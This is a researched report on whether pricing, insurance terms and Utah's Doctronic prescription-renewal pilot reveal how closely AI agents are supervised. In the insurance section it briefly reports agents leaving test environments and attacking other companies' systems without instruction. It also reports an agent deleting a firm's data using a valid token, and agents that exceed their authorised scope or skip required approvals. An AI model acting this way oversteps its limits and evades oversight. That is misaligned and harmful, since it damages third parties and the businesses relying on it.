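Without hidden workers, the vendor earns about 39 cents per conversation. If workers secretly finish half the resolved cases, it loses about 51 cents per conversation, and it breaks even if they finish about 22%. At $2 per resolution, the price Salesforce charges for one of its agents, the vendor could use workers for half the resolved cases and still make a small profit.

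The last row is a bigger problem for the signpost. Someone who earns $6 an hour and spends a minute approving each reply costs 10 cents a case. If the reply waits for that approval, the agent is supervised, yet the vendor still keeps most of its profit. So the price is good evidence that workers aren't handling the cases themselves, but poor evidence that they aren't approving what the agent writes.

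Cheaper computing also leaves the vendor more money to pay workers. Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, reports that Intercom had been spending $250,000 a month on one summarising task before it switched to a smaller model. In the example, cutting the cost of computing from 20 cents to 5 would let the vendor pay for 18 hidden cases per 100 conversations instead of 13. If the price stays at 99 cents while computing gets cheaper, it therefore becomes weaker evidence each year.

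The arithmetic also assumes that nobody is covering the loss. *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (The Letter Two, 2026) reports that Fin was resolving two million issues a week by April. Intercom's guarantee page gives two million a month, which is probably an older figure. At the weekly figure, a loss of 51 cents per conversation would come to about $88 million a year. Most start-ups could not sustain that for long, but Salesforce made $2.03 billion in net income in its latest quarter.

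If people spent ten minutes on each of a million cases a week, the vendor would need more than 4,000 full-time workers, and hiding them would be harder than paying them. The difficulty of hiding so many people is a better reason than the price to believe that software does most of Fin's work.

### Intercom's two guarantees

Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) offers new customers a refund if they are dissatisfied within 90 days and have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. The refund covers only what they spent on Fin. Intercom advertises it as "no questions asked" but reserves the right to refuse a claim made in bad faith, and it can withdraw the offer at any time.

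The refund's $1 million cap hardly matters, because a customer would need more than a million resolutions in 90 days to reach it. A customer with 250 resolutions would get back about $250. The offer still has some value to a cautious buyer, but it is weak evidence about supervision because a customer can claim the refund for any reason.

Intercom's other guarantee has a real penalty, a $1 million payment to a customer in its "success program" if Fin resolves less than 65% of cases. The program is open by application to companies in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month, so Intercom can presumably turn down those it expects to do badly. A customer at the minimum volume with a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so the penalty equals about six months of its fees.

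However, the penalty also gives a vendor a reason to use hidden workers. If Fin resolved only 60% of such a customer's conversations, Intercom would be 12,500 cases a month short of the target. If it paid workers $3 to resolve each of these and collected the usual 99 cents, it would lose about $25,000 a month, so it could do this for more than three years before losing $1 million. There is no sign that Intercom does this, but outsiders could not tell from the guarantee if it did. A vendor could also raise the resolution rate without workers by making it harder to reach a person, because a conversation counts as resolved when the customer gives up.

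At least one smaller vendor makes a similar promise. Fini (2025) lets a new customer cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if its agent misses agreed benchmarks. To qualify, the customer must handle at least a million support requests a year and let the agent deal with 100,000 of them during the trial.

### Salesforce, Sierra and Zendesk

Salesforce has tried several ways of charging for agents. It launched its agent platform, Agentforce, in October 2024 at $2 per conversation. State of AI's *Salesforce AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that it then moved to 10 cents per action and later to subscriptions of $125 to $550 per user per month, and that mid-sized buyers found the changes confusing. Salesforce also sells a licence for unlimited use, according to ITPro.

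In July 2026 Salesforce began charging $2 per resolution for Help Agent, a ready-made customer-service agent. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* attributes the wider move to pricing by result to buyers' worries about unpredictable computing costs. It expects buyers and vendors to haggle over definitions. Help Agent's terms leave room for this, because Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person or leaves unsatisfied, according to CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*. How strict that promise is depends on how Salesforce classifies customers who give no feedback.

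The new price also shifts some risk to Salesforce. Salesforce says Agentforce has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site. At that rate, $2 per resolution averages $1.40 per conversation, 30% less than the launch price.

But Salesforce has kept its older charges by conversation, by action and by user. In December its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that the subscriptions clients buy for their employees were "durable", according to Wheatley. Salesforce now also owns two agents that it sells by the resolution, one at twice the price of the other.

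Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to large companies, charges for agreed outcomes such as a resolved conversation, a cancellation the agent prevented, or an extra sale. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* adds that the customer must explicitly agree to the outcome during the conversation. If this is right, Sierra's definition is much stricter than Fin's, though My AskAI sells a competing product. Zendesk, which sells software for managing support requests, measures its agents' work in "automated resolutions", according to Sacra.

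Payment by result is spreading, though most companies don't use it. In a survey of 830 people who choose business software, 18.7% of enterprises used such pricing in the first half of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*.

Outside customer service, Constellation Research reports that Oracle charges by outcome in healthcare and hospitality and is expanding the practice. Intercom publishes its terms for sales. It charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and 99 cents when Fin classifies one as not meeting them. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much when its own agent decides that a prospect qualifies. The buyer can later check how many of these prospects bought something, but the fee doesn't depend on it.

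### Who pays for a wrong answer

"You only pay when it works" can easily sound like a promise to cover mistakes. For example, a retailer might pay $1,980 a month for Fin to resolve 2,000 cases. If Fin promises 500 customers a $100 refund that they aren't entitled to, and the retailer honours it, the refunds cost the retailer $50,000.

| Promise | What the retailer would get from Intercom |
|---|---|
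| No charge for failure | Nothing. The pleased customers ask for no more help, so Intercom charges $495 for the 500 answers |
| Refund for poor performance | Up to $5,940, if the retailer is a new customer and claims within 90 days |
| Payment for the damage | Probably nothing, and at most a year's fees, or about $24,000 for Fin |

The bottom row follows from Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025), under which Intercom accepts no liability for the results of messages customers send using its services. The terms also exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and limit most other claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Intercom promises to defend customers in court only against claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property.

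In its extra terms for AI products, Intercom gives no warranty or indemnity for anything Fin writes. It also tells customers not to rely on Fin's output without checking it, "including, without limitation, by using human review".

Terms like these are common in software. Atlassian, for example, made customers accept all the risk of using the output of Loom AI, a feature of its video-messaging product. Two contracts are too few to show how often agent vendors refuse to pay for damage, and large customers may negotiate better terms in private. Still, the published terms show that a vendor can guarantee a resolution rate while accepting almost no responsibility for what its agent tells people. A buyer who wants cover for the damage would have to look for an insurer.

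The disclaimers are weak evidence that Fin is unreliable, because a cautious lawyer would include them even for a very good product. It would be much more informative if Intercom dropped them, because the company would then have to pay for wrong answers even when customers were happy with them at the time.

### How far the buyer can check

Intercom lets buyers read every conversation it charges them for, so a buyer could contact a sample of customers who stopped replying and ask if Fin had solved their problem. Outsiders can't do this, and Intercom's terms forbid buyers from publishing information about how well its services perform. The public therefore has to rely mostly on Intercom's own averages and on the buyers it chooses to quote.

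Payment per result also leaves out the cases that the agent passes to people. If Fin resolves 76 of 100 cases, the buyer pays Intercom about $75. If people handle the other 24 at $12.50 each, those cases cost $300, or 80% of the total. The real share is probably higher, because people get the difficult cases. The analyst Staikos makes this objection in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, arguing that most service costs come from messy problems with missing context and exceptions to policy. BTW Media points out that a lower resolution rate may be healthy if the agent passes on risky cases early.

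The price is even weaker evidence of how closely buyers supervise Fin. Intercom charges 99 cents per resolved case whether the buyer's staff watch every chat or none of them. Most buyers probably don't pay people to watch chats all day, since that would cancel the savings, but the same would be true if Intercom charged by the month.

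## Insurance for AI agents: exclusions, dedicated policies and prices

When a vendor's contract leaves the customer to pay for an agent's mistakes, the customer can turn to its own insurance. Most business policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses it didn't consider when it set the price. Insurers call this silent cover. They can remove the doubt by adding an exclusion, a clause that rules out payment for AI losses. They can also sell affirmative cover, which explicitly includes them.

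Insurers risk their own money, and they can ask for information that outsiders never see, such as how often a customer's staff overrule its AI agent.

### Silent cover

| Policy | What it normally pays for | An agent's mistake that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's injuries and damaged property, and harms such as libel | An agent gives unsafe instructions and somebody is hurt |
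| Cyber | Losses from break-ins and other security failures | An agent exposes customers' records |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | Clients' losses from mistakes in the firm's services | An agent files a client's tax return with the wrong figures |

Many losses don't fit neatly under any of these policies. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, gives the deletion of PocketOS's data as an example. No outsider broke in and the agent used a valid token, so a cyber insurer could argue there was no security failure. PocketOS could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token. A professional policy might pay if the car-rental firms sued, but would not normally pay for PocketOS's own work to restore the data. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) sees a similar gap when a chatbot discloses private information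 without any "system intrusion".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. The figure comes from Aon, an insurance broker that employs three of the paper's authors. It can only be a rough estimate, because the paper also quotes a warning that many insurers have no data on their AI exposure.

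The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and so gains if businesses worry about gaps in their policies. The co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurer QBE. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the study's warnings are overstated and point to AIUC's commercial interest.

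### Exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three ISO exclusions for harm from generative AI, any of which insurers have been able to add since January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel, from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

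The forms define generative AI as a trained, machine-based system that can create "content or responses". This includes today's agents, which run on language models, but also chatbots, even if a person checks every word they produce. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes of a loss. A builder who used AI only for one cost estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a claim, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

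Headlines overstate how much the ISO forms matter for most office agents. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, it causes no injury, property damage or libel, so general liability insurance probably would not have covered the loss even without the forms.

Some insurers have written much wider exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes cover for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever used it. Trout and colleagues report that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80% of such filings. AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their AI liability, according to S&P Global.

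An approved form has no effect until an insurer adds it to a policy. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that filings were rising but that nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO forms immediately, which now looks too high. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

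Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from policies that did not mention AI towards either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately. A business could therefore hold four policies and find that none pays for its agent's mistake.

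An insurer that adds an AI exclusion risks losing customers to a competitor, so the spread of these exclusions is good evidence that insurers take AI losses seriously. The same clauses apply to AI that people supervise closely, so their spread does little to show that people have stopped supervising agents.

### Cyber policies after agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on interviews with eight executives, found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. They had to decide whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker and who is liable when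 it causes a loss.

Most insurers were clarifying their existing wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE treats AI as a "risk amplifier", so it still pays if an AI-related event leads to an ordinary cyber incident. This cover is limited, because an agent can cause a loss without such an incident. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit a flaw and expose private data. No conventional attacker would be involved, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised.

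Some insurers were also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model caused losses at many companies at once. Another would apply when an agent worked as designed but made an expensive decision on its own, which some insurers may not treat as a cyber event. If the second exclusion became common, it would be a better signpost than the ISO forms, because it concerns the agent's own decisions rather than every use of AI. Insurers would have little reason to write it if a person always approved those decisions first.

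### Policies written for AI

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI since 2018. If a vendor guaranteed that its software would read 95% of invoices correctly and it read only 85%, for example, Munich Re would pay. Armilla, which sells insurance on behalf of underwriters at the Lloyd's market in London, offers a similar guarantee for vendors and a separate liability policy for businesses that use AI, according to GARP.

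As with Intercom's promise about Fin's resolution rate, a vendor can meet the target by paying people to correct the software.

AIUC links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it revises every quarter. To be certified, companies must reach set scores in quarterly tests. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it had the first AIUC-1-backed policy for AI voice agents, after tests that included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. It wrote that its agents could now be insured "just like any other employee".

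That comparison goes too far, because insurers have decades of claims data on employees' mistakes. Even an agent that passed all 5,000 tests might still fail up to about 600 times in a million similar attacks, and ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use.

AIUC writes the standard and also sells the insurance, which is a conflict of interest. But it has more reason to be strict than a ship classification society, which doesn't insure the ships it inspects. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance audits check a company's rules for when an agent must pass a case to a person. A company could have such rules and still let its agent handle most cases alone.

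Other sellers check much less. Big I reports that Testudo planned to offer its liability policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", but not to companies that develop or sell AI systems. A seller that doesn't audit its customers has little way to know whether anyone supervises their agents.

### Cowbell's policy for small firms

In November 2026 the insurance company Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses whose agents act for them. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, lists the events that can trigger a payment. They include an agent that:

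- exceeds its authorised scope
- acts without a required approval
- exposes data without authorisation
- produces inaccurate or unsafe output
- fails to stay within established controls

The policy can cover the business's own losses, such as money sent to the wrong account or a large bill from an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by other people. Cowbell's examples include an agent that releases duplicate payments without human sign-off, and a bookkeeping agent that files clients' tax returns using outdated rates and without human review.

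Cowbell's *Press Releases* describes the policy as covering agents that "act without human approval", but the approval trigger applies only if the business required an approval. Suppose a firm lets its agent pay any invoice under $5,000 without approval, and the agent pays a $4,000 invoice twice. The agent skipped no approval and arguably stayed within its scope. The firm would have to claim under another trigger, such as inaccurate output, and the insurer might dispute that claim. The approval trigger therefore suits firms whose supervision fails better than firms that have chosen to stop supervising.

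Cowbell considers supervision when it decides whom to insure, assessing how well a business can observe its agents, how much authority they have and what rules govern them. But Bacudo's account includes no requirement that a person approve each action.

Bacudo doesn't give the policy's price or its limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Brokers sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning state regulators have not approved its wording and prices in advance. This lets Cowbell change the terms quickly, which is convenient for a new risk but makes the launch easier to reverse. Earlier, in April, Cowbell added coverage for AI losses to a cyber policy for larger companies, with limits of up to $10 million.

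Trout and colleagues say dedicated policies currently have limits of up to $50 million, and they think the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher. They describe the policies as expensive and often narrow.

### How to read a price

Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year for a policy with a $1 million limit, and expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims. The rest pays for staff, brokers' commissions, the cost of holding reserves, and profit.

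expected claims = $50,000 × 0.60 = $30,000 a year

expected claims as a share of the limit = $30,000 / $1,000,000 = 3%

The price alone doesn't show how often the insurer expects a claim. The insurer might expect one claim for the full $1 million every 33 years, or a $100,000 claim roughly every three years.

Trout and colleagues propose estimating expected losses by multiplying the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use, and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts the estimate for the system, the industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses at the same time. Readers can partly reverse this calculation to estimate the error rate an insurer expects. If the insured agent makes 100,000 payments a year and a mistaken payment costs the insurer $300 on average, expected claims of $30,000 imply 100 mistakes, or one in every 1,000 payments. If the premium stays the same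 when the agent later makes 400,000 payments a year, the implied rate falls to one in 4,000.

The insurer pays only for mistakes that nobody catches. An unsupervised agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 payments would cost the insurer as much as an agent that makes one in 100 if staff catch nine out of ten of its mistakes. A low price therefore shows that the insurer trusts the whole arrangement, including any people in it.

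### Thin data and shared models

An insurer needs many claims to set an accurate price, and it has very few for agents. If the insurer in the example sold 50 such policies and had no claims in the first year, the true chance of a claim could still be almost 6% per policy per year. At that rate, if every claim were for the full limit, claims would average about $58,000 per policy each year, which is more than the premium.

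There is little claims evidence on AI agents, and what exists is often about other risks. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* cites the insurer Coalition's analysis of nearly 200 cyber claims, which found that chatbots featured in 5% of the web privacy claims. Those claims, at most ten, were about recording conversations without consent. By contrast, Swiss Re could compare Waymo's robotaxis with more than 600,000 claims on human-driven cars.

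Older claims also become less useful whenever a business replaces the model inside its agent. Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, adds that agents leave little record of what they did and may behave differently each time. Better records could help. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) tested controls based on records of 1,000 coding-agent runs, which cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, coding runs are easier to record and score than most office work.

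CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Insurers may therefore base prices on supervision that isn't happening.

Shared models make the problem worse. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies' models account for over 80% of business use. If one model has a serious defect, many customers may suffer losses at once. The table compares two extreme cases for an insurer with 100 of the policies in the example, assuming that every claim is for the full $1 million:

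| | Customers fail independently | All customers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premiums | $5 million | $5 million |
| Average yearly claims | $3 million | $3 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 5% | 97% |
| Chance that claims exceed premiums | 8% | 3% |
| Claims in a very bad year | Rarely over $10 million | $100 million |

Average claims are the same in both cases, so 3% of the limit looks like a reasonable estimate for each. But in the right-hand column, one bad year costs the insurer as much as 20 years of premiums. The insurer would also have a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim, so it would learn little about the danger from even a long clean record. Real customers fall somewhere between these extremes.

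*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on a few models the clearest example of a truly new problem for insurers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. This exclusion would make prices more reliable, but it could remove much of what the customer wanted to insure. Without detailed logs, nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

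### Is the risk becoming harder to insure?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurability is "trending the wrong way" because agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, the worst losses are growing, and reliance on a few models could produce many claims at once. In their worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage costs the US economy several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Rosanes rightly stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

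The study also contains evidence in the other direction. From 2023 to 2025, recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold annually, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. The average incident would have had to become about five times as expensive to offset that decline. The authors caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

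Their evidence that losses are growing is not much better. It ranges from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to recent lawsuits over deaths. Many of these cases concern what a chatbot told people, not what an agent did, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that the AI caused the harm. Average losses could plausibly be falling while the worst possible loss grows. Insurers would still have reason to worry, because they must hold enough money to survive the worst year.

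### What insurance reveals about supervision

A policy on sale is weak evidence that businesses leave agents unsupervised. Cowbell can sell its policy to firms that check every payment, and may want those customers most. Higher coverage limits would be better evidence because the insurer would have more to lose, but only if the policy didn't require a person to approve the agent's actions.

Falling prices are ambiguous too, because they might mean that agents make fewer mistakes, that customers supervise them more closely, or that insurers are competing harder. The difference in price between supervised and unsupervised agents would be more informative. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 if a person approves each payment and $200,000 if nobody does. It apparently thinks that approval prevents about three quarters of the losses. If the second price fell to $60,000 while the first stayed the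 same, the insurer would be risking its own money on the view that approval prevents few losses.

Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, so a discount for human approval would not be unusual. The broker Lockton has warned that insurers may price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, 2026). Insurers might also accept machine review instead of human approval. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor plans to monitor its customers' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Wide sales of such policies would be good evidence that businesses had replaced human approval with machine review.

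Paid claims would be even better evidence, because investigators have to establish what happened. If an insurer paid for a loss that an agent caused while nobody was required to check it, the payment would show that the business had left the agent unsupervised and that the insurer had accepted this. One such claim would prove little about other businesses, but a steady flow would strongly suggest that supervision was no longer normal. Insurers usually keep claims private, so outsiders may have to wait for court cases or industry totals.

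Insurers may also sell cover before they can price it, because the first to enter a market gains customers and data. This costs them little while coverage limits are low. If the insurer with 100 policies underestimated its claims by half, it would pay out $6 million a year and collect $5 million in premiums. A large insurer might accept that loss for a lead over its competitors.

In cyber insurance, an insurer's willingness to sell policies was a poor guide to whether it understood the risk. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap in the share of premiums spent on claims between the best and worst quarters of cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points to 74, and prices then rose sharply. The worst insurers had already been selling policies before the surge. If an insurer paid several large claims for unsupervised agents and then renewed the policies on similar terms, that would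 be much stronger evidence that it understood the risk than the launch of a new product.

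## Utah's prescription renewals: an agent answerable for a whole workflow

Liability insurance pays for an agent's mistake only if the insured business is legally responsible for it. In medicine, that responsibility normally falls on the doctor who made the decision. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot to test a different arrangement, in which the health company Doctronic may use an AI system to renew certain prescriptions. At first a doctor must approve each renewal, but later the system may renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

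Utah's AI office runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state suspends particular rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the office, the state's licensing division and the company all signed it in October 2025.

### From request to pharmacy

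The agreement lists 192 drugs, including metformin for diabetes, lisinopril for high blood pressure, sertraline for depression, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. It also lists aspirin, melatonin and vitamin E, so the total overstates the pilot's risk. The agreement bars controlled substances, and Doctronic chose to leave out injections. Fortune (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes drugs for pain management, but the list includes ibuprofen and several muscle relaxants.

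The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, learns that an AI will handle the request, and proves their identity.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label, and the software checks the name and the drug.
3. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician.
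4. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any lab tests that are due.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
6. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and they must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit with a doctor if the AI doesn't clear the request, according to Medical Economics (2026).

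### Three phases of review

| Phase | What doctors review under the signed agreement | Can they stop a bad renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it reaches the pharmacy | Yes |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Only if they are quick |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals, once a month | Almost never |

In January, Doctronic told reporters that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, although the agreement required only 250 patients in total. The state later changed the terms. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If these groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have reviewed at least 2,250 renewals in advance by the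 time the last group reaches phase two.

This is a real improvement, but 250 renewals is still a small sample. If doctors found none of them dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as about 1.2%.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Utah told its medical board in April that a clinician must review each renewal soon after the AI issues it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. A doctor who reviews a renewal promptly may be able to stop it before the patient collects the pills, but with a 10% sample, no doctor would review the other 90% of renewals.

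### Results from the first five months

The state published its first results in May. It gave percentages, which the table converts to numbers per 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted it | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
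| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

Doctronic has advertised that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations and measures agreement on treatment plans. For renewals, the first doctor agreed with the AI 91% of the time.

The state also reports that 97% of the recommended renewals were accepted by at least one doctor. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new illness, the AI and both doctors could miss it. The state has since started an independent review.

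The remaining 3% matter more once doctors stop checking in advance. If Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals a month in phase three, neither doctor would have accepted about 300 of them, and a 10% sample would include only about 30 of those. Most might be harmless. The AI office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that the disagreements in the first months carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

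About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The complaints and questions it had passed on to Doctronic did not concern safety. The lack of incidents in phase one is only weak evidence that the AI would be safe on its own, because a doctor approved every renewal. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought posed little danger to ordinary patients. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

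If Doctronic gives patients in the overcautious cases a free video visit, it has an incentive to reduce those cases, because each one takes up a doctor's time. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The office, however, writes in its FAQ that companies gain nothing by passing fewer cases to doctors. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

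### The medical board's objections

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgment because patients develop side effects, start other drugs or stop benefiting from the one being refilled. In Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gives the example of a blood thinner that was safe six months ago but can be dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

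The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer to whether the pilot was safe in April, but it doesn't address the board's larger worry, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the doctor's approval can be removed.

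The board compares the AI with an ideal doctor. Doctronic notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, whereas its system asks about side effects and new illnesses every time. The fair comparison is with ordinary renewals, which the May results don't include. A doctor who knows the patient may also have a full medical record. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to such records. The state's later slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, listed better use of these records among the state's improvements to the pilot.

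In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. This position is easier to defend than immediate suspension, because it concerns the point at which doctors stop checking renewals in advance. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objects to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork.

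In response to the criticism, the state formed a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a potentially habit-forming barbiturate used in headache pills. But blood thinners were still on the list in July.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. Any extension needs a new decision by the state, and it is unclear whether Doctronic has received one.

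### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Software can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. If an AI collects a patient's history and drafts a renewal, but a doctor decides whether to issue it, the doctor answers for that decision. An agent takes over the whole workflow only when the doctor no longer decides, and then somebody else must answer for the errors.

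Utah has gone only part of the way, since every renewal still carries the name of a licensed doctor, though in the later phases that doctor may never have seen it. The state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A doctor's name on the prescription is therefore weak evidence that a doctor supervised it. The patient can still sue, so the doctor could become the kind of "liability sponge" Fink warned about.

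Patients can also sue Doctronic. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for running the system, and the state forbids participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Intercom, by contrast, disclaims almost all responsibility for what Fin writes. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. The state requires either such a policy or self-insurance, and self-insurance protects patients only up to the amount the company can pay.

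In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to. A patient could argue that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that its software was a defective product. For either claim, the patient would have to prove that the renewal caused the harm.

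Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

### An eye test without a doctor's interpretation

Medicine already had an example of a company answering for an AI's decision. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its output is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the images first.

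IDx, the software's maker, had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin, who did not see the software's results, graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild eye disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures beat the targets set in advance, 85% for detection and 82.5% for clearance.

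IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the diagnosis when a clinic uses the system as directed. The clinic remains responsible for follow-up, such as making sure the patient sees a specialist. This is a costly signal and much clearer than Utah's arrangement, in which a doctor's name stays on a decision the doctor may not have made.

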